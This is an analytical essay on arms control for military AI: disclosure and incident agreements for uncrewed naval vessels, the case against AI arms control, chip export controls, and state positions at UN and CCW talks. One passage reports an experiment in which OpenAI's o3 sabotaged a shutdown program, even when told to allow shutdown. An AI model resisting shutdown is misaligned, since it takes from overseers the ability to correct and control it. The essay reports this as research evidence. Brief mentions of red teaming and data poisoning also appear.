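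4. Observers. States invite foreign officers to selected exercises. They could begin with a demonstration of a defensive system, which reveals less about plans for attack.
5. A hotline. Military officers can reach each other at any hour, and they know in advance whom to call.
6. Incident reports. After an accident, the state responsible explains what happened, and the others can ask questions.
7. Regular review. States meet to discuss the reports and update the list. Five years is a long time in AI, so they would probably need to do this more often than the Vienna Document requires.

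States need not adopt all seven at once. Marijan reports that an earlier UNIDIR study by Puscas recommended starting with easy steps that one or two governments could take and later turning them into multilateral arrangements. A government could publish its military AI strategy without waiting for anyone else.

The regime could also include a few prohibitions. Horowitz and Scharre discuss closing certain areas to autonomous systems, keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control and banning nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and aircraft. When they wrote, they knew of no state that had deployed such craft. Prohibitions like these are easier to accept because states would give up little.

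### What states can disclose and what a rival can use

Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency in military AI. Internal transparency lets a military understand its own systems, while external transparency informs other states or the public. A US-led political declaration of 2023, which 54 states had endorsed by January 2025, calls for methods and data that a state's own defence personnel can audit. A government can meet that standard without disclosing anything to its rivals.

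Disclosure to rivals depends on internal transparency, because a navy cannot explain an accident that it does not understand. Marijan draws on the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to describe two kinds of internal transparency. "Display transparency" shows operators what a system is doing at the time so that they can step in, and a hotline officer needs it during an incident. "Explainability" lets operators work out afterwards why the system acted as it did, which whoever writes the incident report needs to know.

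External disclosures differ in how much they could help an enemy:

| What a state discloses | Example | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A promise that humans will make every nuclear launch decision | Hold the state to its word in public |
| Doctrine | How commanders intend to use drones alongside crewed ships | Plan against it, if the statement is detailed |
| Testing | The procedure for approving a new system, or the test results | Improve its own testing, or look for weaknesses |
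| Deployment | Where and when armed vessels will patrol | Avoid, follow or ambush them |
| The model itself | Code, training data or known faults | Copy the system, deceive it or corrupt its data |

Policy and general doctrine are the safest to share but reveal the least about how a particular machine will behave. Deployment notices are riskier, although a rival may find the vessels anyway with radar and satellites. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system works could show an enemy how to interfere with it or poison its data.

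It is harder to say whether disclosing test procedures benefits a state. In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states publish their procedures without technical details. If this works, every military, including the enemy's, learns how to build more reliable AI. A government then has to decide whether it would rather face a rival with reliable weapons or one with accident-prone weapons.

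Shoker and colleagues propose a middle way between publishing procedures and exposing the model. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team when their article appeared. Under their proposal, states would share the results of two kinds of test. In red teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Evaluations measure how well it performs set tasks. Both show what a model does without revealing how its makers built it. States could also run joint sessions in which rivals watch a model respond. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that testers can try only a small share of the situations a large model may meet, so a good result does not show that it will behave well in a crisis.

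### Two navies in one strait

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to govern encounters between autonomous systems and rival forces, based partly on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Shugart later worked out similar measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Pacific, but no such agreement exists.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. Before the patrols begin, each sends the other a notice.

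| | Northern navy | Southern navy |
|---|---|---|
| Declares where and when | Eastern channel, June only | Whole strait, all year |
| Declares weapons | Machine guns, nothing nuclear | None |
| Declares how to recognise and reach its boats | Lights, markings, a position broadcast, a radio frequency and a duty officer | The same |
| Keeps secret | Twelve boats that steer themselves, when they would return fire, and their software | Six boats that operators steer from shore, what their cameras record, and their software |

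The notices follow the distinction in CNAS's 2024 report between what a rival can and cannot check. The crew of a passing ship can see a boat's guns, lights and movements, and compare its broadcast position with their own radar. They cannot easily tell whether a person or a program is steering, how many small boats are in the area, or when those boats would shoot. The agreement therefore applies the same rules to remotely piloted and autonomous boats.

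Shugart is stricter on this point than the 2021 paper, which considered markings that would show how autonomous a vessel is. That paper also suggested that states might promise a "shoot-second posture", under which their machines would fire only after someone fired on them. The southern navy could not confirm such a promise unless it attacked a northern boat.

One night in June, a northern boat fails to give way and passes 30 metres from a southern patrol ship with a crew of 40. The ship's captain calls the boat on the declared frequency and gets no answer. Then the boat switches on the lights that both navies have agreed to use as a signal that a boat's owner has lost control of it. The captain steers clear and does not try to dazzle or jam the boat's navigation sensors, because the agreement forbids it and it would make a collision more likely.

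The northern duty officer rings the southern headquarters, says that the steering has failed and asks for time to recover the boat. A few days later, the northern navy files a report giving the location, the type of boat and the fault. Southern officers compare it with their radar record. At the next review meeting, the two sides discuss whether uncrewed boats should stay farther from crewed ships.

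Without the agreement, the captain would have seen a rival's armed boat heading for the ship in the dark and had no agreed way to ask why. The captain might have fired on it, and the northern navy might have seen that as an unprovoked attack.

The southern navy still cannot be sure that the fault was real, because its radar recorded the boat's path but not the reason for it. Shoker and colleagues suggest that earlier openness could help. If the northern navy had already disclosed that heavy rain confuses its boats' sensors, and it was raining that night, its explanation would be easier to believe. But an enemy would also learn from that disclosure when to attack. The southern navy might also have caused the incident. Shugart notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed vessel on purpose to learn how its owner has programmed it to react.

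An agreement of this kind deals with accidents but does little about deliberate acts. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, observes that this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Extending the rules to drones would have made the violation clear, but Shugart doubts it would have stopped the pilot. His draft lets either side suspend most of the measures at any time, and he expects governments might do so in a serious crisis.

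### Whether disclosure legitimises the weapons

Supporters of a ban may object that listing permitted activities gives official approval to weapons that should not exist. The Vienna Document is little help in answering them, since it deals mostly with tanks, aircraft and troops whose legality nobody disputes, while the legality of autonomous weapons that target people is disputed. Once states have exchanged annual reports on these weapons for ten years, a ban may look like an attack on normal practice.

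Armies are already using AI weapons, and secrecy has not stopped them. Public declarations could also give campaigners and other governments facts to use against a weapon, as Human Rights Watch did in 1995 when it published details of American laser programmes. States could add a clause saying that declaring a system does not settle whether it is lawful.

Marijan argues that states can combine transparency with binding rules. She sees transparency as a supplement to such rules, not a replacement, and wants states to set clear legal limits on AI in the use of force. Her position is reasonable if both kinds of agreement are within reach. If they are not, her objection to replacing rules with transparency is stronger, because governments that dislike a treaty could cite their annual reports as proof that they already act responsibly.

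### Whether states would tell the truth

Inspections can catch some false declarations, even between enemies. In 1996, soon after the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, soldiers who had fought on opposite sides began to inspect each other's military sites. By 2026, they and their successors had carried out more than 830 inspections, according to the OSCE. They were counting heavy weapons, however. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a boat whether it steers itself, and its owner can change the software after the inspector has left.

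Shugart's solution is for states to declare only what their rivals can observe, such as weapons, positions and signals, because lies about these are likely to be discovered. Claims that nobody can check may do harm even when they are true, because a suspicious rival will assume the worst. A shorter declaration can therefore build more confidence than a full one, but it leaves out the software, the source of many of the new risks.

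The harm a false declaration does depends on how the other side uses it. A state that keeps its own forces and intelligence services loses little from a false report about a rival's budget, but it could lose a ship if it trusts a false signal that an approaching boat is unarmed. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as no signal. The regime is therefore safest when states use declarations to decide what questions to ask and do not relax their defenses because of them.

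### Disclosure as a threat

A state may also disclose its weapons to frighten a rival. Miotto's proposal relies on this motive to some extent, since he expects governments to agree to demonstrations partly to show off their progress, including to adversaries. Marijan cites James Marquardt's finding that powerful states such as the United States promote military transparency for their own strategic purposes. Shoker and colleagues add that states could exaggerate what their AI can do if nobody has tested it.

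A display of strength can still prevent a war, because a government that has seen a rival's drones at work is less likely to start one in the belief that they are useless. But it may also build more drones of its own or rush them into service with less testing, which would make accidents more likely. Joint tests would make bluffing harder, and a standard reporting form could require every state to list failures alongside achievements.

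States would probably resist that requirement. Miotto thinks those with the most advanced military AI are unlikely to admit its limitations, especially to adversaries. They would more readily demonstrate what their systems do well, so rivals could learn very little about the faults most likely to cause an accident.

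## The case against any agreement

If rivals disclose only their strengths, a leading military power may see little reason to sign any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg advised the United States to reject international limits on AI and instead keep the technology away from its rivals. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

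### Why Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control

Arms control usually works by counting weapons and capping their number, but Dodge and Hochberg regard AI as an industrial capability that depends on chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. The same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in what its owner holds. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the part of the article that contains this argument.) This is a strong objection to a ceiling on AI as a whole, but a weaker one to a ban on a single use, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because such a ban sets no numerical limit.

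They also expect China to cheat while the United States complies. They argue that American law would make American companies and forces obey a treaty, but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s and has kept to the test-ban treaty even though the Senate rejected it.

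These cases show that cheating often goes unpunished, but not that a law-bound state must tolerate it. The Allies knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond. Morrow found that states usually answer wartime violations in kind. Peacetime treaties may be different because, as Dodge points out, a government that has praised an agreement to its voters is slow to admit that the agreement has failed.

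Dodge and Hochberg also argue that talks help the follower. China trails in the most advanced models and in the chips that run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as a way to delay the leader and spread its technology. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share nuclear technology for peaceful use, after which some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

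However, a limit that both sides kept would preserve the leader's advantage. The United States and Britain used the naval treaty of 1922 this way when they held Japan to six tons of battleship for every ten of their own, a case that Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) discusses, though Japan later exceeded its limits. The claim that talks help the follower therefore depends on the follower cheating, or on the talks giving it time or knowledge.

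Finally, Dodge and Hochberg propose denying rivals what they need to build advanced AI. The United States and its allies control much of it, including the machines that print circuits onto chips. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to keep chips, cloud computing, software, designs and talent from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, press its allies to do the same, and develop its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that this control will have a "half-life" of five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could extend it to ten.

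### Colin Gray's paradox

Dodge and Hochberg draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). According to LibraryCat's summary of the book, what Gray called the Arms Control Paradox is that the more two countries want to fight each other, the less they will want significant limits on their weapons. Agreements are therefore impossible between enemies who need them and unimportant between countries willing to sign them. Dodge quotes Gray as calling political antagonism "the very reason why arms control must fail".

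Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia today have no interest in stability as Washington defines it, because both governments want to overturn the existing order. Trachtenberg is responding to American officials, who often defend arms control as a way to keep relations with the two countries stable.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is hard to reconcile with Gray's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, yet they agreed to restrict defences against nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one. The American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, believed the United States could build much better defences than the Soviet Union. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird then supported strict limits, because they would restrict Soviet defences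 to the level Congress was willing to fund for American ones. Other officials wanted limits because they thought missile defences made war more likely. Maurer concludes that rivals can sign the same agreement for different reasons, and that each may expect to gain an advantage.

Dodge replies that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces after signing. That is a serious criticism of the treaty, but it does not show that enemies cannot agree to limit a weapon they value. Gray's followers could call the treaty unimportant, but if they say this about every agreement between enemies, no evidence could count against the paradox.

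Gray's claim is stronger as an account of enforcement. Dodge writes that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty and returned to compliance only after relations with Washington had improved. She would still accept arms control "tailored" to the opponent, with a team of internal critics advising each American negotiation and Congress demanding to know in advance how the government would punish violations. Without such changes, she thinks the United States would be safer with no treaties.

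### How chip controls work and where they leak

Developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. US law bars the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. A country that cannot buy these chips, or the tools to make its own, has to train smaller models or spend longer training large ones.

Chip export controls do restrict China. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates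 that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Smuggling is the best-documented leak. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and about eight times the capacity of the data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes.

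Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that the company's chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to one customer, Singapore-based Megaspeed, in June 2025. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies. Huang (2026) said in a written statement that no company could stop smuggling alone.

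Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce its rules without requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are.

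Denial also encourages China to make its own chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million advanced AI chips in 2026, up 136 per cent in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent. The analysts attribute the fall to Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips as well as to American restrictions. Chip counts also overstate China's computing capacity, because its chips are generally less powerful.

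The controls have therefore slowed China without cutting it off. They probably matter most for the largest models. A drone that recognises a tank needs far less computing power, and China can make suitable chips itself.

Dodge and Hochberg admit that the controls leak, and they treat the leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. But the leaks also count against denial, which they propose instead. They write that computing power is not open to "inspections or ceilings", yet denial requires officials to know where the chips are. They can fairly reply that denial is useful even when it works only partly, whereas a treaty that only one side keeps may be worse than none.

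### Whether the argument applies to disclosure

Dodge and Hochberg do not distinguish between banning military AI and disclosing it, but Bauer's *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* treats information exchange as one of the "softer elements" of arms control.

Many arguments against a ban are weaker against disclosure, because a state that declares its weapons still has them if a rival lies, and its declarations can leave out software. Gray's paradox explains why enemies refuse to give up useful weapons, but measures like the hotline between Washington and Moscow do not require them to give up any.

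The worry about helping the follower applies more strongly to disclosure than to a ban, because a disclosure agreement exists to share information and the leader usually has more to reveal. Dodge and Hochberg claim that under past treaties, states willing to cheat learned more about the weapons concerned than states that complied. This risk varies with the subject, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Torr, Huszár and colleagues, 2025) argues about AI safety research. Telling a rival where a boat will patrol gives away much less technology than explaining how the boat recognises a target.

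If Trachtenberg is right, a government that wants to change the existing order may benefit when its rivals are unsure what it will do. It might join a disclosure agreement and report almost nothing of use, which would make the agreement worthless.

### What a lead does not prevent

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to have "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at each level of a conflict. This could deter a deliberate attack, but it offers little protection against a mistake. If an armed boat loses its steering and heads for a rival's ship, the ship's captain has the same few minutes to decide whether to fire, however advanced the boat is. A weaker navy may fire sooner, because it fears it would not survive if the other side fired first.

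A lead in military AI does not stop a state from making its own mistakes either. The United States had some of the world's most advanced targeting software when it struck the school in Minab, but its information about the building was out of date.

Dodge and Hochberg provide some evidence against their own advice to move quickly. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let people shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that such systems are developing "a mind of their own". If so, a military should test them longer before arming them. A large lead would give it time to do so, but only if it were willing to let the lead shrink.

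### Whether denial could lead to war

How denial affects the risk of war depends on what causes wars, and Maurer finds scholars divided on this. If aggressive governments cause them, keeping advanced technology from those governments strengthens deterrence. If fear causes them, denial could make them more likely, because a state that arms for its own defence can frighten its neighbours into arming too. According to a third theory, the danger is greatest when a rising power challenges the leading power, which tries to stop it before it catches up.

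Denying China advanced chips could increase the risk of war in two ways. Chinese leaders who expect to fall further behind may decide that it is better to fight now than later. Controls also reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, because China can no longer buy the best of them legally. Neither argument shows that war is likely. Washington has restricted advanced chip sales since 2022 without causing a war, but leaks in the controls have relieved some of the pressure on China, so nobody knows how it would respond to the much tighter controls that Dodge and Hochberg want.

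Experts also disagree about when the risk would peak. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether it would peak in the uncertain period before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

A government can deny a rival technology and still make agreements with it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it. Denial may also make an agreement more urgent. If the American advantage will erode over five to ten years, Washington could probably get better terms now than after China has caught up.

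### Deeks on allies and unilateral statements

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House legal adviser, agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that AI is a poor fit for nuclear-style arms control. In the podcast interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she says that nuclear weapons are hard to make, have few civilian uses and can be counted, while AI is almost the opposite. She also thinks the main powers distrust each other too much for serious talks.

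Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, considers a global agreement on military AI very difficult without an international crisis, but does not conclude that states should give up on rules. She expects military AI to follow the path of cyber operations, where states broadly agree that existing international law applies but argue about how. She expects more from small groups of allies, such as NATO or the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These allies could privately agree on how to test a system and which senior officials must approve its use. Governments could also publish their own policies.

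Her approach allows states to put pressure on rivals, and she expects them to use espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecutions against what they see as misuse of AI. An alliance could therefore restrict chip exports to China and set common safety standards for its own weapons. The Hoover Institution similarly recommends overlapping circles of international cooperation on advanced AI, starting with close work among allies.

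Better testing among allies and unilateral public statements are more realistic than a treaty that includes every major power, but they achieve less. Better testing would prevent some accidents, including ones that might frighten China, but it would not give an American captain a Chinese officer to call when an uncrewed boat went astray. A public statement, such as a promise that uncrewed boats will never fire first, can at least reach a rival. But Washington could withdraw it at any time, and China would have promised nothing in return.

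## Will the states that value military AI most accept either regime?

In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a voluntary declaration on military AI, and in November the United States and Russia refused to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. These refusals count against both regimes, but they are stronger evidence against a ban, because nobody has yet asked the leading powers to exchange the annual declarations, advance notices and incident reports that a visibility regime would involve.

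### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states review the convention every five years, and an expert group spent three years preparing for the 2026 conference. On 4 September the group agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented them the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies to them, require human judgement and control, and set out measures on risk and accountability. They leave open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

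Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to turn these elements into law quickly. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Their proposal did not name any weapon to ban. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States offered a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

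Russia's delegate had said in September that there was no convincing reason for new prohibitions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how humans would control them. Russia was willing to continue the expert group, but as a place for discussion.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank during the week. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account gives the successive wordings in detail:

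- Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol.
- By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
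- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but its legal form is undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less positively. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel alongside the United States and Russia as an opponent of stronger terms.

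Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" even after the text had stopped promising a treaty. No draft ban was under discussion, so Russia was resisting a process that might lead to binding rules rather than the terms of a particular ban. Russia and the United States gave up very little by accepting the final mandate, because either can veto whatever the talks produce.

Such a refusal need not be permanent. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers, but that meant giving up one planned Army weapon. The Pentagon now plans much of its future force around autonomous systems, so a similar reversal would require it to give up far more.

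### What the UN votes show

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee and then in full session. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes record governments' positions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) reproduces the UN's account of the 2023 committee vote. The United Nations names the opponents in the Assembly's 2024 vote, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the opponents in the latest committee vote.

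| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 8, including China, Israel and Turkey |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9 |

In 2025 the committee approved the resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The General Assembly then adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

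Overall support has barely changed, but some states have changed their positions. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one. Israel went from abstaining to opposing. India opposed the resolution in 2023 but was not among the opponents in 2024 or 2026.

The United States may have changed its vote partly because the resolutions became more demanding. The 2025 text asked the CCW to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations, and the 2026 text called on it to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The American government also changed in January 2025. The Pentagon already valued military AI before then, so military value alone cannot explain the change in the vote.

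The 163 states that voted yes may not all want a ban, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 supporters of a binding instrument at the November conference, although fewer states belong to the CCW than to the UN. A government also risks little by voting for negotiations that it expects Russia to block. Some governments that value autonomous weapons may have voted yes knowing that they would not have to give anything up soon.

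Other governments may be sincere. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that the number of states willing to negotiate from the expert group's text rose from 42 to more than 70 in a year. Stop Killer Robots noted that the original 42 included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

If the CCW stays deadlocked, these states could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did over cluster munitions. Le Poidevin reports that In den Bosch warned before the conference that some might. Russia told the September meeting that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to it. A breakaway treaty would probably begin without several of the states in the table below.

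### Why voluntary texts also lost support

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary texts. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. About 60 endorsed a longer "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

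The A Coruña declaration contains 20 principles. Its signatories affirm that humans remain responsible for AI weapons, and they support clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, where this is consistent with national security. This principle comes closest to disclosure, but each government decides what its security allows.

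Signing the declaration would have required little of the United States, because the Pentagon already had its own rules on testing autonomous weapons and on human judgement in using them, and the declaration gave no one the power to check compliance. The United States is therefore more likely to have refused because it did not want international commitments on AI in general, or did not want to make them with this group of states, than because it wanted to protect a particular weapon.

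The United States had written a similar text three years earlier. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023, asks states to test their systems, train their operators, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. States that endorse it also promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures. They decide what is appropriate, and the declaration sets no reporting format or deadline and names no body to report to.

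American diplomats recruited other countries, and the endorsing states held their first full meeting in March 2024, but China, Russia and India stayed out. The effort appears to have stalled after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and because the text is voluntary, the United States can stop sponsoring it without breaking a commitment.

These events count against the view that states will accept voluntary measures easily. They suggest that a change of government can end even an initiative that places almost no burden on states, and that support shrinks as the texts become more specific. However, three summits are too few to separate the effect of more specific texts from that of the growing rivalry between the United States and China.

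The refusals are much weaker evidence about whether states would accept disclosure between rivals. The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration mostly concern what a government does inside its own armed forces. They do not require a navy to say where its armed boats will patrol, explain an accident or answer a rival's questions. A government could reject these texts as empty and still want a hotline, or sign them and still refuse to tell its rivals anything.

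Whether a government accepts a regime also depends on who else is in it. At a summit, it makes promises to dozens of countries, many of which have no armed drones near its forces, whereas a disclosure agreement between two navies gives each of them something in return. In 2014 the United States and China agreed to notify each other voluntarily of some major military activities and to follow common rules when their ships and aircraft met. China has therefore already accepted a limited exchange with its main rival, though not one that covered AI.

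### Where ten military powers stand

The table below covers ten states that develop, buy or use military AI on a large scale. "Did not oppose" means that the state voted for the resolution, abstained or missed the vote.

| State | Evidence that it values military AI | Binding ban | Disclosure and voluntary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Asked Congress for about $74 billion for drones and autonomous systems in 2027 | Opposed the 2026 resolution; prefers a non-binding text | Wrote the Political Declaration; did not sign the 2026 REAIM text; belongs to the Vienna Document |
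| China | Seeks AI for every domain of warfare in its procurement notices | Would ban a very narrow class; abstained in 2023; did not oppose in 2026 | Endorsed the 2023 REAIM text, but not those of 2024 and 2026 |
| Russia | Fights a war in which drones fly most strike missions | Opposed the 2023, 2024 and 2026 resolutions | Left the Vienna Document's information exchanges in 2022 |
| Israel | Used AI to help choose targets in Gaza | Abstained in 2023; opposed in 2026 | Attended the 2023 summit without endorsing its text; has not disclosed its targeting procedures |
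| India | Unveiled 75 defence AI products in 2022 | Opposed in 2023; did not oppose in 2026 | Endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 REAIM text |
| Ukraine | Relies on drones for most strike missions; needs ones that resist jamming | Did not oppose in 2023 or 2026 | Signed the 2026 REAIM text; belongs to the Vienna Document |
| Turkey | Exports armed drones to many countries | Abstained in 2023; did not oppose in 2026 | Belongs to the Vienna Document |
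| South Korea | Plans more uncrewed forces as its supply of conscripts shrinks | Did not oppose in 2023 or 2026 | Hosted the 2024 summit; signed the 2026 text |
| Britain | Plans to spend over £1 billion on a digital targeting network | Did not oppose in 2023 or 2026; wants further CCW talks that preserve consensus | Signed the 2026 text; published its rules for defence AI in 2024; belongs to the Vienna Document |
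| France | Created a defence AI agency in 2024 | Would ban weapons that work wholly outside human control and regulate others | Signed the 2026 text; belongs to the Vienna Document |

The evidence of how much each state values military AI is uneven, so the table cannot rank the ten states precisely. An American budget request gives a sum of money, while Turkey's export record mainly shows that other armies want its drones, most of which people fly by remote control. All ten states still have a stake in the technology.

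Only three of the ten opposed the 2026 resolution. Ukraine did not, although it is at war and has at least as much reason as the others to want drones that work without a radio link. States that value military AI do not always vote against talks about limiting it. Britain's position suggests one reason. In September, its delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and keep the consensus intact. Such a mandate cannot promise a treaty as long as Russia rejects binding rules, so Britain does not have to oppose a treaty.

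The last column divides the states differently. Britain, France, Ukraine and South Korea all signed the 2026 REAIM text, and three of them also report on their forces under the Vienna Document. These states seem more willing than the United States, China or Russia to accept voluntary rules. But most of the states that receive those reports are friends, so the reporting is weak evidence of what a state will tell a rival.

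A state that supports one restraint on military AI may oppose another. France would ban some autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, according to the United Nations.

### Why China can support a ban

China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It told the September 2026 meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. Its stated position is closer to that of the campaigners than to that of the United States, but China and the campaigners mean different things by an autonomous weapon.

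In a position paper for the CCW in 2018, China listed five features:

1. The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that exceed human expectations.

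China treats these as features of a single type of weapon, so a system that lacks one of them would fall outside the ban. A drone that searches a stretch of road, recognises tanks and attacks them without human approval is an autonomous weapon under the definition the Red Cross uses. Under China's definition, it would not count if its owner could call it back, or if it attacked only tanks and so did not kill regardless of target.

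Few commanders would want the remaining weapon, which could not be recalled, might attack their own troops, and would change in ways they did not expect. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth feature adds little. In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have much the same five features, and regulate "acceptable" ones.

The definition lets China support a ban without giving up any weapon it is known to want. In 2018 China also asked for a ban only on using such weapons, not on developing them, which would still let it continue its research and watch what its rivals built.

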